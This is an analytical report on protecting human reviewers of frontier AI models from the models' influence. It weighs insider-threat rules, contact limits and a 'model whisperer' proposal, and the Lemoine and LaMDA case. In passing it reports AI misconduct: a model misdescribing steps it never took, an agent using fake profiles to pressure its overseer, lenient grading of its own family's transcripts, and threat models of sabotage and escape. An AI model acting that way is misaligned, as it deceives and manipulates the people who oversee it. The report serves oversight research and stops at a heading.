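# Staffing rules that protect the people who monitor AI systems from those systems' influence

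## The people who monitor frontier models and the staffing rules of sensitive jobs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the companies that build them employ people to check how they behave. Some of these people read records of what a model wrote or did. Others talk to new models before release, approve or refuse the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves), or decide whether a model is safe enough to release. This report uses "reviewer" for anyone who reads, tests, approves or judges a model's outputs or actions for safety.

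Reviewers read fluent text written by the models they judge, and it can persuade or reassure them when they ought to stay sceptical. For staffing purposes, influence is a change in a reviewer's beliefs, feelings or decisions that a model's output causes and that the evidence does not justify. This definition excludes cases where a reviewer learns something from a model's sound argument.

Nuclear forces, banks and intelligence agencies have long had to worry that someone might sway or recruit their trusted employees. They use staffing rules that set how many people an action requires, how long one person may hold a post and which contacts staff must report. It is unclear whether such rules would protect AI reviewers, because almost nobody has tried them on reviewers and measured the result.

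### What reviewers see and what they can authorise

Humans never read most records of a model's behaviour. An automated monitor, often another model, reads them first. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that models under test had reached the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, and Claude then reviewed those. People read far fewer transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, reports that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand, while the company generated tens or hundreds of thousands for testing.

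Someone who reviews a flagged transcript reads a finished record of the prompts, the replies and often the model's written reasoning. The reviewer does not interact with the model, so the model cannot adapt to that particular person. Reviewers usually cannot stop anything on the spot, but their reports can change how the company trains its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such case. Staff who reviewed training records by hand noticed that some practice environments were rewarding destructive actions. A wider audit then found that around half of the environments for computer use either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

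Contractors are the largest group of testers who talk to models. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. That averages about 2,700 exchanges each, though a few people may have had far more than the rest. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Their preferences and test results feed into training and safety evaluation, but no single contractor authorises anything.

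Specialists have fewer but longer conversations. For Mythos Preview, Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, conducted 259 manual interviews with two unfinished versions of the model. A clinical psychiatrist spent around 20 hours with an early version, in thirty-minute sessions three or four times a week. Each conversation took four to six hours in total, so at that pace it lasted two weeks or more. Like expert witnesses, Eleos and the psychiatrist gave evidence but could not block the model's release. Anthropic published their findings in the document that makes the case for its decision, including the psychiatrist's view that the model is likely to evaluate its own behaviour accurately. Other outsiders get much less time. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model's system card, complains that outside testers now have only days.

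Employees who use a model for ordinary work are also reviewers, though less obviously. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card was published, and their casual reports were used in the assessment of its behaviour. They had relied on the model daily before they reported whether it worried them, and the company describes it as "broadly popular" among them.

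Approving an agent's actions is closer to the work of a control-room operator. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of oversight as a system that an attacker might target, and maps what passes between its parts. The overseer receives operating data from the AI system and advice from separate decision-support software, and can correct the system, override an output or shut the system down. In practice, a person approving a coding agent's next step sees the proposed command and any explanation the agent attaches. They may spend a whole working day making these decisions, each very quickly. Their authority is narrow, but an action they approve, such as a deletion, takes effect at once. Software now does part of this job too. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding tools, a classifier allows or blocks actions, while some destructive operations still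 need the user's explicit consent.

Ditz and colleagues also borrow from earlier research a list of four things an overseer needs: enough knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, fitting intentions, and self-control, meaning that the overseer's actions remain his or her own. Their examples of lost self-control are fatigue, intoxication and threats from another person. Being persuaded by the model would belong with these examples, though it would be harder to notice than any of them because the overseer would still feel in charge.

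Leaders at the top of the chain decide on release and internal use. Before letting Mythos Preview work as an agent inside the company, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test. The specialists condensed the results into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Leaders in that position have the widest authority of anyone in the chain, but they may have had very little contact with the model, and they receive the results as a summary. In this case the summary was favourable, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the 24-hour test had missed the most worrying behaviours, which came to light only through monitored use.

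### Three routes of influence

The most familiar way for a model to influence the people who monitor it is through a single conversation. A tester asks a question, the model answers persuasively, and the tester leaves with a new belief that the evidence does not support. People who approve agents' actions face the same risk in a shorter exchange, since one confident sentence of explanation may determine whether they look further.

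Long acquaintance influences a reviewer through rapport, the liking, trust or felt understanding that builds up over repeated contact, even if no single reply is persuasive. Many models start each conversation with no memory of the last, so the shared history exists mainly in the reviewer's memory. In the psychiatrist's sessions with Mythos Preview, nothing carried over from one long conversation to the next. Within a conversation, however, the psychiatrist found the model "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word", and a person who pays others that kind of attention is usually liked.

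The third route is indirect. A reviewer who never speaks to a model may still read much of what it writes, such as a summary of its own work or its verdict on another model's transcript. In early tests, Mythos Preview tended to misdescribe its own work, for instance by reporting steps it had not carried out, and Anthropic said the model's competence made this harder to spot. Models also help build the tools used to evaluate them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that Anthropic admitted its staff had used that model, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic itself acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence such tools.

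In a plainer example from September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the safety assessment of its successor, Mythos 5.1, and access to many internal discussions, then asked whether the draft was fair. The model's published answer called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and listed some omissions. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and explained why it had left those items out. This is not improper, and an extra check by a well-informed reader may well catch errors, but anyone who reads the assessment now reads a model's opinion of it first. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which is a reason not to treat one Claude model's view of another as independent.

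The indirect route reaches the people with the most authority, and a rule that shortened conversations would leave it untouched.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-documented case of a tester who came to side with a model dates from 2021 and 2022. Tiku (2022) describes most of it in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Blake Lemoine spent most of his seven years at Google on search and personalisation, and moved to the company's Responsible AI group after the pandemic began. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, as part of his job. He had signed up to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful speech.

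While discussing religion with LaMDA, Lemoine noticed that its replies referred to its rights and personhood, and he decided to press further. On another occasion he brought up Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with human orders or human safety. Lemoine had always thought that this law made robots into slaves. LaMDA replied with a question about whether a butler is a slave. When Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, LaMDA responded that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine later said that this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

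In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which included replies in which the chatbot described a deep fear of being switched off. The interview he made public that June (Lemoine, 2022, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*) was a composite. He and a collaborator at Google had joined several sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts for readability, but they had not edited LaMDA's answers. Vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed it.

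Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. He later said that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). On 6 June Google placed him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before losing access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people, asking them to take good care of LaMDA in his absence, but nobody replied. The story appeared in the Washington Post on 11 June, and by the end of July Google had fired him (Prater 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*).

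Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a good deal of evidence against it. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that AI researchers outside the company agreed almost unanimously that he was wrong.

The case is useful for studying influence. Google assigned Lemoine to a narrow test, and over some months he arrived at a belief far outside it, then acted on that belief in ways Google had forbidden. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and admired Lemoine as the company's conscience, read a shortened version of his document and saw a computer program in it. She had not had the months of conversation that he had. That fits the idea that those conversations led to his belief, but she was also an expert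 who had already warned in print about this kind of illusion, so the comparison can't show whether her expertise or her lack of contact with the system explains why they disagreed.

Other details make the cause even harder to identify. Lemoine was an ordained mystic Christian priest, and he said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and only then tried to prove it by experiment. The number of people who tested LaMDA for as long without being persuaded is unknown. Testers could also influence LaMDA. When Tiku first tried it and asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said she had not treated it like one, and once she followed his advice on phrasing, the conversation flowed. A tester who can steer a model towards one kind of answer may be hearing his own expectations repeated. The record can also be explained without assuming that LaMDA aimed to persuade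 Lemoine.

Agüera y Arcas felt some of the same pull as Lemoine but still rejected his claim. In an article published that same week, he described his own conversations with LaMDA and wrote that he had "felt the ground shift under my feet". A person can have a strong impression of a system without changing their judgement, and a safeguard has to deal mainly with changes in judgement.

### Insider risk and the borrowed rules

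Security specialists would classify Lemoine's disclosures as insider risk. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe a human insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and insider risk as the security risk that comes from trusting people with access. They sort cases by characteristics that include intentionality, which ranges from deliberate sabotage to unwitting harm, and external influence, the extent to which someone else manipulated, directed or coerced the insider. They add that most known insiders turned harmful after joining an organisation, so screening at hiring would not have caught them.

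They study the AI system as an insider. In the case of reviewers, the employee is still the insider, and the model is the outside influence, a role usually filled by a foreign intelligence service. Lemoine acted knowingly and openly. A more worrying reviewer is one who is influenced unwittingly and passes a model as safe, believing the judgement to be entirely their own. "Betrayal" doesn't describe this well, so insider risk is better defined as the risk that someone with authorised access does harm, knowingly or not.

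Four kinds of rule have developed in response to this risk. Martin and Mercer warn that much of personnel security is based on custom and has only limited evidence behind it, so a rule's age doesn't prove that it works.

The two-person rule comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. The United States military requires at least two authorised people to be present during sensitive work on these weapons, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A launch also requires more than one officer. The rule assumes that whatever has corrupted one person has probably not corrupted the other. That assumption becomes doubtful when both people spend their days reading the same model's output.

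Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of its steps. Bookkeepers have applied it for centuries by keeping the person who handles the cash away from the ledger. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied a related idea to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they recommended locks that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could open them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now includes separation of duties in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. One of the catalogue's examples is that staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit.

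Rotation and compulsory leave come from banking. Rotation moves people out of a post, or on to different work, after a fixed time. Compulsory leave takes them away from their work for a short period. Under the Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance, banks should keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, because many frauds need daily attention from the person running them and tend to fail when a colleague takes over.

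Finally, intelligence and defence agencies make staff report certain contacts. Under a US directive in force since 2017, people with access to classified information must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation, even if nothing improper has happened and they do not yet see any reason for concern.

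## The case for applying insider-threat rules to AI reviewers

Intelligence agencies make staff report even friendships that look harmless, because recruitment can begin with one. The argument for giving AI reviewers similar protection is that a persuasive model resembles an outside recruiter. Both have regular contact with someone an organisation trusts, and both can do harm by influencing how that person uses their legitimate authority.

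### The model as recruiter

According to Martin and Mercer, insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. Recruiters exploit psychological weaknesses that everybody has to some extent, so an organisation cannot protect itself simply by hiring sensible people. It has to assume that an outsider will eventually win over a few of its staff, and limit what those few can do.

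A model has some of a good recruiter's advantages. It does not tire or lose patience, and its training data may include every insider case on the public record. Martin and Mercer think that people are more likely to over-trust a model that is nearly always right than one that is often wrong, and that a long record of accuracy could let one very damaging falsehood go unnoticed.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Martin and Mercer cite research that found sycophantic tendencies in nearly all mainstream language models, and they attribute these to fine-tuning that pushes models too far towards pleasing the customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, describes a related failure in its report on safety measures, in which a model can learn to appeal to its evaluators' biases instead of producing useful work. Reviewers' preferences feed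 into training, so a model that happens to please reviewers may become better at pleasing them.

The comparison is weaker on intent. A recruiter has a plan, but Martin and Mercer doubt that present language models intend anything, and call them "bullshitters rather than outright liars". There is some evidence that agents can pressure people in pursuit of a task. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that an agent in a cybersecurity test had used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing a software project. But the argument for staffing rules does not depend on what models intend, because a second signature limits the damage a misled employee can do, whether the cause was a scheme or an accident of training.

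Two of the security services' practices are harder to apply to AI reviewers. One is deterrence, which means making would-be insiders feel that they are likely to be caught. It works only on people who know they are doing something wrong, and a reviewer under a model's influence may feel especially conscientious. The other is treating contact as a warning sign. An agency can tell its staff to avoid foreign intelligence officers, but an AI company pays reviewers to talk to the model, so a duty to report every contact would only record routine work. A useful reporting duty would have to cover changes in a reviewer's relationship with the model, such as a new reluctance to report its faults.

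### From the AI as insider to the people around it

Most writing on insider risk and AI treats the AI system, rather than its human reviewer, as the insider. Martin and Mercer apply the usual steps of personnel security to a model instead of an employee. Before trusting a model, an organisation would read the model card (the developer's description of the system) much as it reads a CV, and might check a register of past misconduct kept by a body such as the UK AI Security Institute. It would then monitor the model's behaviour.

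*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to models inside the US government. Most of its writers work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The paper reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that damage national security, and argues that models now meet both. It calls for the government to test models adversarially in the settings where it will use them, monitor them continuously and tighten controls as weaknesses appear.

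These measures all target the model, but the same reasoning applies to the people around it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that official US definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", even by someone who believes the act is righteous, which includes a reviewer who passes an unsafe model in good faith. They also list "cleared personnel" alongside documents and networks as resources a deployed model can access, so an organisation that guards its networks against a model has the same reason to guard its staff.

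Martin and Mercer give the example of a model that persuades a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. The company could prevent this by fixing the model's permissions in advance, which is a control on the model. It could also protect the manager by requiring a colleague who had no part in the conversation to countersign the decision. This would work even if the model's argument were very good, provided that the colleague did not hear the same argument second-hand.

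Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, come closer to this position because they treat the human overseer as a target. Their countermeasures for staff are mainly training and disclosure. Overseers would learn to recognise manipulation, practise through simulated attacks and role play, and know how to escalate a threat or a bribe. Policies would define conflicts of interest and require staff to declare them.

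Ditz and colleagues aim these measures at human attackers, such as criminals and foreign governments, who might trick, threaten or pay an overseer. Their analysis includes AI agents, but as a danger to login credentials and activity logs. Training would probably transfer to reviewers easily, since a company could stage a role play in which a model tries to reassure the trainee. Disclosure transfers badly because an overseer who takes a bribe knows about the money, while a reviewer whom a model has persuaded believes the new opinion is sound and has nothing to declare. Ditz and colleagues call their list a minimal set and leave the question of how well the measures work to future research.

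Ditz and colleagues' worked example is an AI system that helps doctors read retinal scans. The doctors use the system's suggestions and are also supposed to oversee it, and a doctor might neglect that oversight if doing it properly would expose a mistake of their own. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, with power spread among different parties. AI companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic's staff, for example, both used and oversaw Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who has built weeks of work on a model has a reason to hope it is sound, even before the model has written anything persuasive. Separation of duties would give the formal assessment to people who do not depend on the model, though such people will be hard to find in a company that uses its models so widely.

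### A proposal based on NIST's personnel controls

The forum post *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* is the most detailed attempt to write rules of this sort. It addresses "mildly superhuman" systems that might talk their operators into releasing them, and does not argue that such persuasion is possible. Its main recommendation is a new job, the "model whisperer". Only whisperers would talk to a newly trained model. They could not change code, permissions or other infrastructure, so a model that won one over would gain an ally who could do very little for it. Other staff could talk to the model once it had passed checks for dangerous persuasiveness, as long as nobody had modified it since. The post also recommends limits on contact and conversations held in pairs.

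There is some reason to worry about the first people to work with a model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards had not been deployed (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). If so, early testers would be working with a model whose behavior nobody knows yet.

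By keeping everyone else away, the rule would reduce the number of people a model could influence, but also the number who might notice something wrong. Wider use by Anthropic's staff revealed Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviours, and a few whisperers with limited access might have taken much longer to see them.

The proposal explicitly assumes that manipulation is hard for both people and automated systems to detect, that it is gradual, so no single message is enough, and that it does not spread. On this last assumption, someone persuaded by a model does not gain the power to persuade others. Otherwise, keeping whisperers away from the infrastructure would achieve little, because a persuaded whisperer could win over an engineer who has access. Blake Lemoine's case gives this assumption slight support, since his last appeal to colleagues went unanswered.

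The proposal includes periodic psychological checks and exit interviews, but it also assumes that colleagues and software cannot easily tell when a model has influenced somebody. If that assumption is right, it is unclear what the checks and interviews would pick up.

The detailed rules, which the author calls "mostly a sketch", follow the personnel section of SP 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

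| NIST control | Proposed rule for model whisperers | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Good psychological health, in the family too; low neuroticism; optionally, little online presence and an unusual background | Mostly guesswork |
| Re-screening | A check about every three months on psychological health and alignment with the company's mission | Good reason to repeat checks; no validated check to repeat |
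| Termination | Access ends within 24 hours; exit interview on attitudes to AI and loyalty to humanity | Ending access is ordinary security practice; the interview is a guess |
| Transfer | No move to any other post in the company | Plausible reasoning, no evidence |
| Access | Restricted access, reviewed every three months | A well-known problem in human staff |
| External staff | None | One incident, of a different kind |
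| Sanctions | Removal within 24 hours for evading limits, gaining access to infrastructure or model weights, or trying to bring others into contact with a model | Based on conduct that others can observe |

Access reviews have the firmest basis. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees accumulate access over the years because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. Regular reviews address this directly, and they work the same way whether or not a model or a spy is influencing the employee. The three-month interval is the author's own choice.

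The screening criteria are much weaker. Martin and Mercer report evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism go with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. Neuroticism, the trait the author wants to screen for, is not on that list, and a tendency to exploit other people is unlikely to help much in predicting who will be taken in by a chatbot. A small online presence is meant to stop a model from working out a whisperer's psychology from what that person has published. This is reasonable, but it would exclude many safety researchers, who publish under their own names. An unusual background is supposed to make a whisperer harder to read, but that criterion would not have screened out Lemoine, a priest working as a software engineer.

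Most known insiders turned after they had joined, so repeating the checks makes more sense than relying on a single one at hiring. But the repeat check measures "alignment to the company mission", which is an odd test for people whose job may be to tell the company that its product is unsafe. A reviewer who became more critical of the company might fail, while one who came to like the model and wanted it released might pass easily. The exit interview has a similar defect. A whisperer may leave with a more favourable view of AI because a model charmed them, or because they spent a year testing it and found it well behaved. Only the first counts as influence, and interviewers who ask about attitudes cannot tell which happened unless they also review the evidence the whisperer saw.

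The ban on transfers is mainly meant to keep whisperers out of jobs that involve handling model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, or setting the company's long-term direction. If persuasion is slow and invisible, this is a logical precaution. But it also means that the people who know the models best could never help to run the company. Good candidates might well refuse a job that they could never leave for another role there.

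Excluding outside staff would shut out specialists such as Eleos AI Research, whose independence is part of the reason for inviting them. The Next Web describes an incident that makes exclusion look sensible, but there is no suggestion that a model had influenced the people involved. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its systems and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Nobody took model weights or customer data, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, although the route had been open for several weeks.

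The sanctions apply to acts, so a supervisor would not need to judge anyone's state of mind. They would have applied to Lemoine when he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He had already formed his belief by then, so they would have limited its consequences but not prevented it.

The author skips position risk designation, which deserves more attention than some of the controls included. Under this control, an organisation grades its posts by the harm their holders could do and fits the checks to the grade. AI reviewers range from contractors who authorise nothing to research leaders who can decide for the whole company. Identical checks for everyone who talks to a model would fall mostly on people with little authority and would miss leaders who only read the summaries.

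The author says nobody can test these arrangements properly yet, because superhuman persuaders don't exist and the best human ones cost too much to hire. The suggested substitute is to train a strong model to steer a weaker one, standing in for a human, towards a chosen outcome. The author expects that the strong model would probably find strange inputs that work only on the weaker one, which would reveal little about a long, ordinary conversation with a person. The test might still help to compare contact limits or rephrasing, but it could not show whether low neuroticism protects anyone.

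### What AI developers disclose

AI companies already use some insider-threat rules, chiefly to protect model weights. Anthropic (2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 on the web page where it records changes to its safety policy. The plans included approval by more than one person for access to model weights, staff education on insider risk and a "structured insider threat program" that would encourage people to report risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the two-person control as a working measure that requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources.

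According to the same report, Anthropic's security standard for its stronger models does not cover "sophisticated insiders", and the company concedes that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far. It defines these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, whether or not they are especially skilled or malicious. Until May 2025 the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. Most reviewers presumably lack access to those systems, so the standard covers them, but it is meant to protect the weights. Requiring a second approval to open a file will not stop a reviewer persuaded by an AI system from writing a lenient assessment.

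Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Mythos Preview model describes a threat model in which an AI system manipulates an organisation's "systems or decision-making". It examines six pathways. In two, the model holds back on safety research or undermines it. In two others, it plants weaknesses in code or corrupts the training data of later models. In the last two, it escapes or keeps running inside the company without permission. Persuading staff is not one of the six, although a persuaded employee could make several of them easier.

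A reviewer under a model's influence is also hard to place in Anthropic's division of responsibility. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats caused largely by the model's actions and excludes those that depend on intentional harm by humans. When a reviewer approves something dangerous in good faith, a human has taken the decisive action without intending harm, so an analyst could reasonably assign the case to either category or to neither.

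The February risk report also briefly considers whether a model could persuade the people investigating it. Anthropic expects that if staff followed up strange behaviour by Opus 4.6 while it was in use, the model "would not succeed at convincingly justifying" blatant misconduct. The company adds that it did not evaluate how well these investigations work and that they might miss subtler problems. Relying on this expectation may have been fair for Opus 4.6, but a more capable model would need a fresh judgement, and preferably a test.

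Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, goes further on insiders in general. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It recommends industry-wide controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive, but says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy also warns that AI systems may one day produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and says assessors should then consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. This addresses the indirect route of influence, through documents, by raising the standard of evidence, but it doesn't change who does the assessing.

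Some of the policy's procedures resemble the borrowed rules, though Anthropic adopted them for other reasons. Risk reports go to both the chief executive and a designated safety officer for approval, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. External reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and no family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. No similar condition covers a reviewer's attachment to the model, and the main text has no rule for an employee whom a model has persuaded to take its side.

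The Frontier Model Forum's report does not discuss two-party authorisation or insider-threat programmes. It covers only measures built into models and the systems around them, and expressly excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. It briefly discusses human review, calling people "potentially less exploitable" than other kinds of monitoring in the near term because they may be better at judging ambiguous cases. It lists speed, scale and privacy as drawbacks, but does not mention that a model might influence the human reviewer.

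More may soon depend on those reviewers' judgement. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. When a test stops distinguishing between models, reviewers have to weigh less definite evidence, and their independence becomes more important.

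### Poor prediction and the cost to trust

Critics of personnel screening can draw much of their case from its practitioners. Martin and Mercer write that the profession is still struggling to find valid and reliable signs that a person is becoming an insider. A weak test is especially harmful when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a model has influenced 2 of a company's 200 reviewers, and a quarterly check detects four in five such people but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured real ones. Each check would flag about 21 people, of whom the model would have influenced only one or two. If the errors were random each time, about a third of the uninfluenced reviewers would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year.

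The proposed checks are intrusive as well as inaccurate. Questions about relatives' mental health would be unlawful in many workplaces. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids employers to ask for a family medical history. A company already keeps its testers' conversations with a model, so storing them takes away little privacy, but searching them for signs of affection would be more intrusive. Testers who knew about the searches would write more guardedly, and the company would learn less about how the model behaves with someone who speaks freely.

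These are good reasons to be selective about which rules to borrow. They count heavily against personality screening and attitude interviews, which depend on predicting or detecting a state of mind, but much less against requiring a second approval, limiting each person's authority or regularly reviewing access. These latter rules apply to everyone in a post, so using them doesn't accuse anyone or require a theory about who is vulnerable. They also hold up better when the outsider is a model. Anything written about a screening test may end up in the model's training data and help it coach people through the test, whereas a second approval is still required even when everyone knows about the rule.

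Martin and Mercer see personnel security as a way to build trust inside an organisation as well as to reduce risk, and one of its tools is a confidential channel through which colleagues can raise a concern. Whether reviewers used such a channel would depend largely on what happens to the person the concern is about. A reviewer who could admit to feeling protective of a model and then spend a few weeks on other work would lose little. But under the forum proposal, a whisperer who failed a re-screening could not move to any other post in the company, so the safest course would be to keep quiet.

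## The case for limiting contact between reviewers and models

Limiting contact reduces every reviewer's exposure to a model, so it can help even if nobody can tell which reviewers the model has influenced. The idea goes back to *Thinking inside the box* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how to control an "Oracle AI", a very intelligent system that acts on the world only by answering questions.

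Armstrong and colleagues wanted to forbid long, undirected conversations between an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and its operators. Operators would ask narrow questions, and many independent experts would study the answers. A short exchange on a fixed subject gives the system little chance to learn how to persuade a particular person, and an answer that fools one expert may not fool the rest. The danger of an AI manipulating its operators was already familiar from the AI-box games, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

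These restrictions suit people who want information from an AI system. An engineer who asks an oracle AI for a bridge design loses little by discussing only bridges. But a reviewer needs to learn about the system itself, and can't find out whether it flatters people or lies to them unless someone gives it the opportunity.

The argument for limiting contact is that training can only make people so resistant to manipulation. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) recommend teaching employees to recognise manipulation, but they expect bribes and threats to be easy to recognise and deception to be "by its nature very difficult to spot". A researcher quoted in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

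Expertise may not protect reviewers. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's account of its staff's first weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, when several specific claims circulated that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. None of the large claims held up. Ordinary enthusiasm could explain this without any persuasion by the model, but these people knew a great deal about language models and still overrated this one.

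### Limits on time and medium

The forum proposal for "model whisperers", the small group who alone would talk to newly trained models, would also limit anyone in contact with a model during early testing to one message every four minutes and require an hour's break after an hour. Kori (2025), in *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation*, had already suggested sessions of no more than 30 minutes and a maximum of two hours a day, mainly to prevent fatigue. A slow pace also gives reviewers time to think about each reply, and breaks give them a chance to talk to somebody else.

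Software can enforce such caps easily. In 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges a session and 50 a day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. It did so because long sessions tended to confuse the underlying model, not to protect users. Microsoft then raised the session limit to six exchanges and said it planned to raise it further.

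A one-hour limit may be far too long to prevent persuasion within a single conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their opinions, in conversations that averaged nine minutes over seven turns. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people in the control group accepted more of the persuader's case early in a five-turn dialogue, with no significant change from one later turn to the next. Neither experiment involved professional reviewers, who might be warier. But an hourly limit would not have interrupted any of these conversations, so it must be useful mainly for slowing influence that builds up over days. The four-minute rule would stretch seven turns to nearly half an hour, but it is unclear whether people would use the extra time to become more sceptical.

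The forum proposal would also have reviewers begin with text only, after which the company would add images, then audio, then video, and finally audio and video together. This prevents a warm voice or a sympathetic face from influencing reviewers while the model is least understood. But text is persuasive even by itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), one written conversation moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, though only 1.9 points remained some months later. Starting with text requires little change, since most reviewers already work in text, but it doesn't protect them from persuasion in the medium they use most.

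A stricter version would limit the model to mathematical proofs, code or scientific writing. This is the closest modern equivalent of the oracle's narrow questions, and it has the same drawback. A reviewer who sees only proofs cannot find out how the model behaves towards someone who is lonely or easily flattered.

### A small group, working in pairs

The forum proposal would have the company run pre-programmed tests on a new model and let weaker models question it before any person talks to it. The first people to talk to it would be whisperers, who would be cut off from the company's infrastructure. The closest real example is Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, which IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls an important and overlooked detail. But that hold did not create a separate group of people with no other access.

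Whisperers would always work in pairs. One would approve each of the model's messages before the other saw it, and the two could not talk to each other directly. They would also have very different backgrounds, so an appeal that worked on one might not work on the other.

This arrangement fits badly with the proposal's own assumptions that influence is gradual and hard for other people to detect. If they are right, each message will look harmless and the approver will seldom have a reason to block anything. The approver also reads everything first, without protection. Kori has a different design, in which two operators work on the same question and record their findings separately, and a serious discrepancy triggers another check. That would work even if neither operator noticed anything odd, provided the model had not pushed both in the same direction. It is closer to the panel of independent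 experts that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

### Memory and rewording

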